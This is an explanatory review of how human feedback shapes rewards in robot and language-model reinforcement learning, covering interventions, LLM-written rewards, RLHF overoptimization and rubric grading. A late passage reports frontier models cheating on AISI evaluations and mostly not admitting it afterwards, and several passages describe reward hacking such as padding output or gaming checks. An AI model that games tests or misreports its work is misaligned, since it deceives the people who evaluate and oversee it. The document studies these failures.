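The tasks, robots, training times and starting positions all differed, so the papers don't show which difference was responsible. Operator skill may also matter, given how specific the advice on takeovers is. Teams also usually know their own method better than the one they compare it with. The large gains over HIL-SERL are therefore good evidence that it can fail on fairly ordinary tasks, but weak evidence of how much better any of the new methods would be if other teams used them.

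### Replacing the operator with a recording

AutoSERL, the method in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trains robots without a person at the controls. Liu et al. noticed that operators mostly stepped in for a few predictable problems, such as the robot hovering in one place, wandering away from the target or getting caught on something. Software can detect these problems by comparing the robot's position with a single recorded demonstration.

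The software follows a section of the recorded demonstration that moves forward with time. If the robot is more than two centimetres from the nearest point in that section, and that point lies ahead of the robot, the software steers the robot back. If the robot stops making progress near the target, the software moves it to a safe position and replays the relevant part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten interventions, the software permanently stops intervening.

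| Minutes of training to succeed in 50 out of 50 trials | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 | 6 |
| Insert a power plug | 8 | 8 |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Open a drawer | 45 | 45 |

AutoSERL used one demonstration instead of 20, and was faster on three tasks, tied on two and slower on one. Its final policy also improved on the demonstration, taking 54 steps on the power plug task instead of 99.

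Stopping the interventions was important. On the drawer task, a version that kept intervening throughout training improved for a while and then got worse, probably because the robot came to rely on the help and because the software sometimes mistook small movements for being stuck.

These tasks suited AutoSERL because the robot always held one object and brought it to one target. In the comparison with HIL-SERL, everything also started from the same position. AutoSERL still learned the task when the researchers varied the plug's starting position by up to three centimetres, but they did not test HIL-SERL this way. A single recording can't show how to recover from many different kinds of failure, but a person can respond to unexpected problems, such as a part falling, tangling or turning over.

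### The cost of constant attention

The share of steps under human control is the usual measure of an operator's work, but it leaves out the time spent watching. In the PACT experiments, multiplying this share by each task's training time gives a rough average of 40 minutes at the controls for HIL-SERL and 24 for PACT, about 40% less. But the operator had to watch the whole run with both methods, and the length of the run fell by only 22%, from 81 minutes to 63.

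The time a person spends supervising each task also doesn't fall as tasks are added. The ten HIL-SERL policies that people could correct took 21.5 hours to train in total, and each can do only one task. RECAP retrains after collecting a batch of attempts, and experts monitor only some of those attempts. Even so, its espresso task used 429 corrected attempts and 414 autonomous ones.

Liu et al. give operator fatigue as a reason to automate the interventions, but none of these experiments measured how an operator's corrections changed over a session. Most sessions lasted under three hours, so the experiments also provide little evidence about supervising a robot for a full working day.

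Other evidence that inconsistent corrections matter is mostly indirect. Amin and colleagues warn that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts don't correct equally well each time. In the ReF-HIL experiments, keeping the robot close to human movements helped on most tasks but slowed it down when fitting a gear, and the researchers think inconsistent corrections may be the reason. To reduce this problem, Iavorskaia and colleagues told their operators to step in when the robot was likely to fail, cause damage or get into a state it couldn't recover from, and to let go as soon as it could continue.

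Poor corrections should harm reinforcement learning less than imitation learning, because a clumsy correction is still useful if it leads to a success that the robot can later improve on. RECAP loses some of this protection because it labels every correction as good.

### Who decides whether the robot succeeded

Even when software handles the takeovers, someone has to judge which attempts succeeded. In AutoSERL, a person did this by hand. In RECAP, people rated several aspects of each attempt, and the software combined their ratings into one label. HIL-SERL needed a person only to provide examples for the classifier, which then judged every attempt during training.

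A classifier saves time, but it has to be extremely reliable. HIL-SERL's classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate on test images. Suppose a classifier checks 100 images during each failed attempt and has a 0.1% chance of misclassifying each one as a success. If these errors are independent, about one failed attempt in ten will still earn a reward. Luo and colleagues sometimes collected extra examples to correct such errors, which adds a little to the operator's work.

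If it matters how the robot does the task, the label has to cover that too. In the Res-HIL experiments, the robot was supposed to fit one edge of a lid into an opening and then the other. The robot trained with HIL-SERL sometimes pushed the lid straight through, which could damage the parts. Its success rate was 84% when the researchers counted these attempts as failures, but it would have been 100% if they had checked only that the lid was in.

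## Rewards written by language models and checked by people

Language models can write reward code and simulators can train many policies at once, so software can now do most of the trial and error in reward engineering. The resulting reward is a program that people can read and edit, unlike a reward model. This process still needs a way to judge which policy behaved best, and people help by choosing between videos, writing comments and checking whether the scores make sense.

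### Eight rewards for pressing a button

Most systems of this kind repeat the same five steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the environment, often including the simulator's source code, and writes several candidate reward functions.
2. The software checks that each candidate runs without errors.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each candidate.
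4. A written score, a person or another model evaluates how the policies behave.
5. The software keeps the best candidate, and the language model revises it.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round in which a simulated robot arm learns to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which ran. After practising for a million steps with each, the arm pressed the button in 89% of attempts with the best reward and in none with the worst. The software kept the best reward and showed the language model how that reward's parts, such as "reach" and "press", had changed during training. The model used this to write a revised version.

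These details can show where an attempt fails. If the "reach" part of the reward quickly rises to its maximum while the "press" part stays at zero, the arm is probably getting to the button but not pressing it, so the reward for pressing should be larger. The success rate alone wouldn't show this, because it would also be 0% if the arm had never moved.

### Eureka and expert-written rewards

This approach became well known through *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 simulated tasks involving ten kinds of robot. Each search had five rounds, and GPT-4 wrote 16 rewards per round. The researchers ran five searches for each task, so they could try up to 400 rewards per task.

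Eureka's rewards did at least as well as those written by the benchmarks' designers on 24 of the 29 tasks (83%). The average improvement was 52%. The paper's abstract describes Eureka as outperforming the experts on 83% of tasks, but according to the main text, that figure includes ties.

The experts had an advantage in the comparison because the training settings had been tuned to suit their rewards, but Eureka had one too, because its search chose among candidates using the same score that decided the comparison. Eureka's early rewards were worse than the experts', so the results show only that a language model can replace an expert's tuning when it has many attempts and a reliable score.

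People could still improve Eureka's results. On several two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues used a human-written reward in place of Eureka's first round. The search then produced a better reward than either the person or Eureka had alone, even when the human reward was poor. They suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them. Booth and colleagues' participants had the same difficulty even with only four numbers.

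A person's knowledge also helped Eureka train a simulated hand to spin a pen. The researchers first trained the hand to turn the pen to random positions, then to follow the sequence of positions that makes up a spin. A policy trained to spin the pen from the start could not complete a single cycle.

Eureka can also use written comments in place of a score. To teach a humanoid to run, a person watched the result of each round and described what should change. Twenty people unfamiliar with the work then compared this runner with the best one from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the runner trained with comments, which was a bit slower but had the steadier gait the person had asked for. Text2Reward, a system from the same period, also revises its code in response to typed comments, but it writes only one reward per round.

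### REvolve and human choices

For a task like driving, writing a good score can be as hard as writing the reward. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) used people's choices instead. In each of seven rounds, GPT-4 wrote 16 rewards and the software trained a policy on each. Ten people then each compared 20 pairs of 30- to 40-second videos. They also ticked boxes to say what was good and what needed work, and the software turned their answers into sentences for GPT-4.

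The software converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Every reward starts at 1500, and after each comparison its rating changes:

new rating = old rating + 32 × (result − expected result)

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If two rewards are both rated 1500, the expected result is 0.5 and the winner gains 16 points. A reward rated 1500 has an expected result of only 0.24 against one rated 1700, so it gains about 24 points if it wins.

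Eureka keeps only the best reward from each round, whereas REvolve keeps a population divided into groups. A new reward joins its group if its rating is at least the group's average. GPT-4 writes the next rewards by changing one part of an existing reward or combining the best parts of two. A reward that isn't the best overall can still contribute a useful part, such as a good rule for smooth steering.

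A separate set of people compared the finished policies, which received these ratings:

| Source of the reward | Driving | Humanoid running | Opening a door with a robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a human driver) | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve with human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve with a written score | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka with a written score | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
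| Expert | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback improved both methods on all three tasks. It raised REvolve's Elo rating by 46 to 72 points, a modest gain which implies that people would prefer the policy trained with human feedback about 57% to 60% of the time.

A full REvolve search used 1,400 comparisons. Watching the two videos in each comparison one after the other would take about 27 hours in total. Hazra and colleagues say that RLHF needs far more data, but their evidence is a video-classification dataset with 650,000 clips. Christiano and colleagues had used only 700 comparisons to train reward models for simple simulated robots. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. REvolve's clearer advantage is that people can read the reward it produces.

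The searches also took a lot of computing. Each round of the driving task took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors, so seven rounds took about two weeks, and the researchers ran each search only twice. They then used the best driving reward to train a new policy in heavier traffic. It lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000, compared with 71 for a policy trained with the expert's reward and all 1,000 for a human driver. The reward may not be the reason the policy fell so far short of the human, since the researchers think it sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars.

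### A visual model as the judge

A model that can interpret video could do the viewing instead of people. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) built a system called RDA, in which such a model splits the instruction into smaller steps, views each policy and scores every step from 0 to 1. It also explains each score, and the language model uses the explanations to revise the reward.

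In one task, a humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target without losing contact. A policy trained on a Eureka reward threw the package to the target, which counted as success. RDA's early policy leaned on the package with its chest. The visual model gave the two-handed step a score of 0.5, with a comment that the hands were barely touching the package. RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the package by the contact of whichever hand was touching it less, so the robot earned nothing for moving the package forward if either hand came off.

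RDA's rating for following the instruction on this task rose from 0.30 to 0.68, while Eureka's was 0.28. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, although Eureka completed the tasks slightly more often. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the gap was smaller, with RDA at 0.95 and Eureka at 0.87.

However, these ratings came from GPT-4.1, and the judge inside RDA was GPT-5. Models from the same company may make similar mistakes, so part of RDA's advantage could come from learning behavior that such models overrate. People can easily see the difference between pushing and throwing a package, but smaller improvements are less certain without human ratings.

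### Thirty design choices and four clear improvements

By 2026 there were many such systems, but their developers had tested them with different tasks, models and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* rebuilt 14 of them in one framework, called BIRD, and compared six on 21 simulated robot tasks. Five of the six could train 40 policies per search, while the sixth, CARD, trained only four. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards.

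REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA did best on the humanoid tasks. None of the other systems was consistently better than the rest. This version of REvolve used the benchmark's scores in place of human choices, so its success supports keeping a varied population of rewards but isn't evidence for or against the value of human preferences.

The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices by switching them on in existing systems. Only four clearly helped:

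- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most from its own reward during training, which may not be the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking candidates by whether their policies completed the task
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work

Many plausible ideas had no clear benefit, including tips on reward engineering and feedback on each part of the reward. In the earlier Eureka experiments, however, removing the part-by-part feedback lowered the average score on nine tasks by 28.6%. The newer language model may need less guidance, but the tasks and systems also differed, so it is unclear why the results differed.

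Revising the rewards often added little. Eureka wrote 16 candidate rewards in total, and the researchers varied how many it wrote at once. On seven of ten object-handling tasks, writing all 16 in one round worked about as well as revising one reward 16 times. A single round did worst on the other three, which were among the harder tasks. When a task is fairly easy, most of the benefit may come from trying many rewards and keeping the best.

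The researchers then built a simple system by changing RDA one choice at a time. They tried 24 versions on four tasks and stopped at one they called ERA-U. It prompts the language model to explain its design before writing code, replaces the current best reward only when a new one beats it, and shows the visual judge both images and data from the simulator. A second system, ERA-S, is identical except that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's own reward. ERA-S came first overall and ERA-U second, but only ERA-S had a clear lead over REvolve. Both kept their places when the researchers excluded the development tasks.

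### What two human raters saw

Two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 clips for completion and natural movement to check whether high scores meant good behaviour. They did not know which system had produced each clip. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
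| Simple object handling | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Basic movement and balance | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assisting a patient | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The low correlations in the last two rows have different causes. People rated the assistive tasks too generously, as they often couldn't see the tool's contact with the patient. On the humanoid tasks, the benchmark rewarded upright, forward movement even when it didn't look like walking. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's target reward, and all nine looked unnatural to the raters.

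The most worrying example was a robot arm that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's standard reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN of force, which is about the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. A separate reward in the same benchmark, which represents patients' preferences, gave the policy a low score. The simulator therefore had the information needed to catch the problem, but the reward used to rank the policies did not sufficiently account for it.

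The study was very small, and both researchers rated completion for only 24 clips. The humanoid clips covered just two tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for their correlation runs from 0.04 to 0.47. The exact correlations are therefore unreliable, but a few clear failures are enough to show that a high score doesn't guarantee acceptable behaviour.

The visual model's ratings of poor policies were about as close to the benchmark score as people's. On high-scoring policies, however, its ratings were off by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. A search that relies on this model may therefore be poor at distinguishing good policies from very good ones.

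### Fair driving in Gran Turismo

Racing is a harder test because a driver has to be both fast and fair. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent trained to race in the PlayStation game. The game doesn't fully enforce the rules of racing, and in elite races a human steward decides whether a driver has broken racing etiquette (Sony AI, *Peeking Under the Hood of GT Sophy*).

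At its first public race in July 2021, GT Sophy lapped faster than the human drivers when alone on the track, but racing against them was more difficult. In Gran Turismo's account of the project, Wurman says the team underestimated how hard it would be to teach sportsmanship without making the agent too aggressive or too timid. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line* adds that the agent's conduct depended on its skill and its training opponents as well as the reward.

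Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, list the hand-built reward of a later GT Sophy, which may differ from the 2022 version:

| Term | What it rewards or penalises |
|---|---|
| Progress | Distance gained along the track |
| Off course | Time with any tyre off the track |
| Wall | Hitting a wall |
| Collision at fault | Causing a crash, in proportion to the square of the difference in velocity |
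| Any contact | Touching another car, whoever is at fault |
| Passing | Gaining a place, with a penalty for losing one |
| Steering change | Large, sudden turns of the wheel |
| Steering history | Frequent changes of direction |

Because the relative speed is squared, the penalty for hitting a car at a relative speed of 10 m/s is four times the penalty at 5 m/s. The penalty for any contact also applies when the fault formula does not place the agent at fault. The passing term discourages the agent from repeatedly overtaking a car and dropping back, because the agent loses reward each time the other car passes it.

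RL experts and game designers had refined this reward over time. The 2025 team tried to replace that work with a one-sentence instruction to win races while following the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards and the software trained agents on five of them. A visual model described the agents' driving in 15-second clips, and a language model used the descriptions to choose the better agent in each pair. One of the researchers then watched the overall winner and wrote comments for the next round.

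The finished agents raced 19 of the game's built-in drivers from last place. To count as valid, an agent could spend no more time off the track or touching other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. The researchers ran each version of the system ten times:

| System | Valid agents | Agents that beat GT Sophy's average place |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
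| One reward per round, human comments (as in Text2Reward) | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several rewards per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A few human comments per run therefore made a large difference, mainly to whether the agent drove fairly. The gap between ten valid agents and three is unlikely to be due to chance. But the person giving the comments was an expert who knew the system, and the tests used one car on one track. Time in contact with other cars is also only a rough measure of sportsmanship, because an agent could force opponents off their line without touching them.

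The automatic judge was fairly good at choosing between agents. It agreed with people familiar with the game 74% of the time, while people agreed with each other 79% of the time. Most of its ability came from data such as the cars' positions and speeds. With this data alone, it agreed with people 71% of the time. With video alone, it agreed only 63% of the time, although the people had also used only video.

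The system also used Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to discard unpromising rewards before training. This probably helped little, because the coefficient needed about 100 earlier choices to predict results much better than chance, and each run collected at most 40. The system saved experts' time but used a lot more computing, because the 20 trial agents in a run needed as much training as four complete GT Sophy agents, which take about ten days each.

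Most of the generated rewards had similar parts to the human-written one, and all 200 that the researchers examined covered progress, collisions and leaving the track. The weights were harder to get right. The researchers adjusted the weights in the rewards from two poor runs to closely match the best generated reward, then retrained the agents. One agent finished in better positions but still had more collisions than expected.

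### What people still need to specify and check

Language models can now do most of the writing and tuning of rewards, but they depend on a person to say what counts as doing the task well. Instructions usually describe the goal but leave out much of how to achieve it. For example, someone who asks a robot to scratch a patient's itch may not think to add that it shouldn't injure the patient. People can notice such omissions by watching early policies, so their short comments between rounds can be very useful.

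People also need to check that the judge has the information it needs to score the task. The BIRD researchers found that their visual judge had been scoring clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and they had to render the videos again. They also found mistakes in some task descriptions. For a task that depends on force or speed, the judge needs those measurements as well as the video.

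Checking only the ratings that a judge is unsure about may not be enough. In the BIRD study, human raters' low-confidence ratings were no further from the benchmark score than their medium-confidence ones, though the differences were small. It is better to start by checking the highest-scoring policies, because the software is about to build on them and the visual judge was least accurate there.

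## Language models: from preferred summaries to expert grading criteria

Unlike the force a robot puts on a patient's arm, the quality of a summary can't be measured with an instrument. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action adds a *token*, which is a word or part of one. The model usually receives one reward, when the answer is complete, and setting that reward requires a way to judge how good the answer is.

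Researchers have long scored summaries with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. But a better summary may score low because it uses different words, and a summary that swaps the people in a story can score high because it shares nearly all of them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that ROUGE scores matched people's preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the paper's improved model.

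Medical advice is even harder to score. The right answer depends on the patient and on what they forgot to mention. Several replies may be equally sound, and a single dangerous sentence can spoil an otherwise good reply.

### Learning from 65,000 comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, started with a model trained to imitate the summaries that Reddit users write for their own posts. Hired labellers compared pairs of summaries, 64,832 in all, and a reward model learned from their choices through the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to increase

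reward = r − β log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here r is the reward model's score for summary y, π(y) is the probability that the new model writes it, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes it. If the new model is 20 times as likely to write a summary and β is 0.05, the penalty is 0.15 points. AlphaStar's similar penalty protected skills learned from people. This one also keeps the summaries close to the kind the reward model has learned to score.

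People preferred the resulting summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate, 43% of the time. A larger model trained with human feedback did better, and people preferred its summaries about 65% of the time after the researchers adjusted for length. It also summarized news articles well without being trained on them.

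Labelling took thousands of hours, which suggests at least about two minutes per comparison, compared with a few seconds for Christiano and colleagues' video clips. The researchers wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and told labellers how they were doing. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Training the larger model by reinforcement learning took about 320 days of graphics-processor time.

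The team could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. The study therefore shows that comparisons can improve a model beyond the summaries it learned to copy, but not that an hour spent comparing summaries improves it more than an hour spent writing them carefully.

### When the reward model's score and the real quality part ways

The reward model was biased toward longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained hard enough on such scores can learn to pad its output.

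Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize against an early reward model by training several policies, each with a different drift penalty. People liked the summaries more at first but less with further training, even though the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually, the summaries the reward model scored highest tended to be the ones people liked least.

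Measuring this decline precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then trained policies to score well on the smaller models while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called *over-optimisation*.

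They also tested a simpler method, *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The gold score closely followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. (This β is unrelated to the penalty's.) For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets.

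If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75.

Random error explains only part of this. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error that varies just as much, an answer that scores two points above average is only about one point better than average, which is still a gain. Gao and colleagues point out that such noise could never make the gold score fall. So some answers must earn high scores for reasons that have little to do with quality, and training steers the model toward them.

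Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the decline and raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the researchers found no clean formula for the effect of extra comparisons. Developers therefore can't easily calculate how much more labelling they need.

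Strengthening the drift penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. The penalty limited how much the policy exploited the reward's errors, but it did not make the reward more accurate. Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on people's choices.

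### When raters prefer the wrong answer

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model was right by definition. Real raters make mistakes, some of them systematic. In an earlier summarisation project that Stiennon and colleagues built on, labellers favoured summaries copied largely from the original text. The model learned to copy, and the researchers thought the results were fairly poor.

Training can also turn a slight bias among raters into a near certainty in the model's answers. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the wrong answer's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the policy that best balances reward against the drift penalty gives the wrong answer 98% of the time.

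More raters of the same kind would only measure the 0.41 more precisely. The rating has to come from someone who can spot the error, such as a doctor, or from someone with the time and tools to check. Stiennon and colleagues could correct their labellers because they could recognise a good summary themselves. They suggest training AI systems to help evaluate work that people can't easily judge, but they did not test this.

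### Answers that a program can check

A program can check some answers without a human rater. It can compare the answer to a sum with the correct one, run code against tests, or verify every step of a formal proof. Developers call training on such checks *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A persuasive tone doesn't increase the reward, and each check takes little enough computation to run on millions of attempts.

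People still need to exercise judgement, but they do it before training starts. Someone has to choose which tests the code must pass, and confirm that the formal statement of a theorem means what mathematicians think it means. IFEval, a popular test of whether models follow instructions, shows how a check can fail to measure what people want. It covers 25 kinds of rule that a program can verify, such as word counts and forbidden characters. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) note in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that a model could pass by writing nonsense that avoided commas and the letter "c".

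Agents also look for ways around checks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models search a computer system for hidden text without breaking certain rules. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.6 Sol took forbidden shortcuts in 12.6% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations.

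The Next Web adds that most of the models did not acknowledge doing anything wrong when asked afterwards. Two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 (14.1%) and GPT-5.5 (11.4%), cheated at rates similar to GPT-5.6 Sol's. These figures are for finished models rather than models in training, but a shortcut that passes a check during training earns the same reward as honest work.

A check on the final answer also doesn't assess how the model reached it. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that adds written criteria to such checks, for instance to penalise spurious steps in a mathematical argument that happens to reach the right number. In one case, combining checks for closed problems with criteria for open-ended ones worked better than either alone.

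### From a checklist to a reward

A rubric turns one hard judgement into several easier ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every question its own list of criteria, each with a weight. A language model marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is

reward = Σ (weight × mark) / Σ weight

An automatic check is the special case with one criterion.

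One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm, so the reference answer recommends starting with about 150. The table applies four of the question's seven criteria, with the weights the researchers used in training, to two invented answers. Answer A recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but leaves out the formula.

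| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the standard formula | 1.0 (essential) | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 (essential) | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only part of the total | 0.7 (important) | 0 | 1 |
| Says that the test results indicate severe acidosis | 0.3 (optional) | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **1.3/3 = 0.43** | **2.0/3 = 0.67** |

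The safer answer correctly scores higher, but the dangerous one still gets 0.43 because a weighted sum lets good arithmetic make up for a harmful dose. If the model's other attempts at the question averaged 0.3, training that compares attempts with one another would make answer A more likely. Calling a criterion "essential" therefore doesn't make it a requirement. Mehta and colleagues' version of the formula can subtract a separate penalty for serious errors, but they left this off when they trained a model to follow instructions.

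The grader can also read the whole rubric and give a single mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked slightly better overall than the fixed sum, but a single mark makes it harder to see why an answer got its score.

### HealthBench and its 262 doctors

The best-known collection of expert criteria is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 doctors from 60 countries and 26 specialties. The criteria, about ten per conversation, cover whether the reply is accurate, complete and clear, and whether it takes account of the context.

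GPT-4.1 did the grading. OpenAI found that its marks agreed with doctors' marks about as often as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. This is reassuring, but doctors don't always agree, and a grader that matches their average agreement could still make mistakes that a policy would learn to exploit.

OpenAI built HealthBench to evaluate models, but Gunjal and colleagues also used it for training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in several ways on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, then scored it on 1,000 others against the doctors' criteria.

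| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reward from a grader's overall mark | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, made without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Doctors' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, made with reference answers | 35.9% |

The top two scores are too close to separate. Model-written rubrics were about as good as the doctors' when the model was given a reference answer, and clearly worse when it wasn't. The expert's knowledge still mattered, but the expert could supply it as a reference answer, which may take less time to write than a list of weighted criteria.

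The low score for imitation is surprising, since the model was copying experts. One reason may be that the experts' answers don't meet the experts' criteria. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) found that the human-written replies in HealthBench did not score highly on HealthBench's own rubrics. A doctor can list ten things a good reply should contain and still leave several out when writing one. Judging may be easier than writing, just as judging was easier than playing for the people who trained bowling agents to beat them. But the rubrics may also demand more than a patient needs to read, in which case the imitation model was better than its score suggests.

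Weighting the criteria by importance made little difference. In a separate test, a model trained on rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for one trained with them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. For an expert with limited time, writing more criteria may be more useful than adjusting their weights.

### Can models write the criteria themselves?

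Two 2026 studies are much less favourable to model-written rubrics. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers for which people's preferences were already known. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each task without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. AI judges then tried to pick the preferred answer in each pair. Gemini 3 Pro was right 57.3% of the time with no rubric, 60.4% with a rubric it wrote itself and 82.5% with the human-written one. Across seven judges, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with the judges' own.

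One task is to calculate what 120,000 will grow to in 30 years, but it gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric gives credit for noticing this and asking for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a total. The model can calculate compound interest, but its rubric doesn't reflect that a good adviser would ask for the rate first.

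Using more computation to generate rubrics did not help, and GPT-4o mini was slightly less accurate with 32 generated rubrics than with four. However, giving Gemini 3 Flash eight human criteria instead of two raised its accuracy from 75% to 85%. Even with the full human rubrics, judges were wrong about 15% of the time or more, partly because they chose answers they had marked as failing a crucial criterion.

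The researchers deliberately selected pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, or in which the reasoning contained hidden errors. The gap on ordinary questions is probably smaller. The judges also wrote their rubrics from the question alone, without the reference answers that made a large difference in Gunjal and colleagues' work. Finally, this study measured the choice between two answers, while Gunjal and colleagues measured the result of training. These differences probably explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

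Tkachenko and colleagues tried to improve model-written rubrics by testing them on real answers. Their system, Rubricon, drafts five rubrics. For each criterion, it takes the share of a strong model's answers that pass and subtracts the share of a weak model's answers that pass. It keeps the draft with the highest average difference, looks for missing criteria by writing answers designed to fool the rubric, and deletes criteria that favour the weak model.

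They then ranked eight models' answers to each question, once with Rubricon's criteria and once with the experts'. On HealthBench, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.39, the highest of the six methods they tested but still low. A likely reason, given in *RubricRAG* (2026), is that model-written rubrics capture the general intent but miss the fine-grained clinical criteria that doctors include.

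An imperfect rubric can still be useful for training. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on Rubricon's criteria scored 20.5% higher on the doctors' rubrics than it had before training, and 4.5% higher than one trained with the best rival method. The researchers did not train a model on the doctors' criteria for comparison. They recommend that experts always review generated rubrics, which they say takes far less time than writing them from scratch, though they don't report either time.

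### What nine hundred expert tasks can teach

Mehta and colleagues, at the data company Surge AI, had experts write prompts about everyday professional work, such as making a schedule under many constraints. Each prompt came with 10 to 40 grading criteria. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 of these tasks, and the share of criteria it met on unseen tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A model about 60 times larger, without this training, met 73.9%. The trained model also improved by 8.4 and 10.1 percentage points on two tests from other teams.

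Partial credit matters a lot on such tasks. A model that meets each of 20 independent criteria 95% of the time will meet all 20 on only 36% of its attempts. Rewarding only perfect answers would therefore give even a good model a sparse reward, while a rubric gives a dense one.

The experts spent much of their effort on the grader. After writing a criterion, the expert marked a sample answer by hand and checked that the grading model agreed. The expert then edited the answer so that the correct mark changed, and checked that the grader's mark changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader flagged the phrase "his heart". The expert had to specify that only repeated stressed consonants counted.

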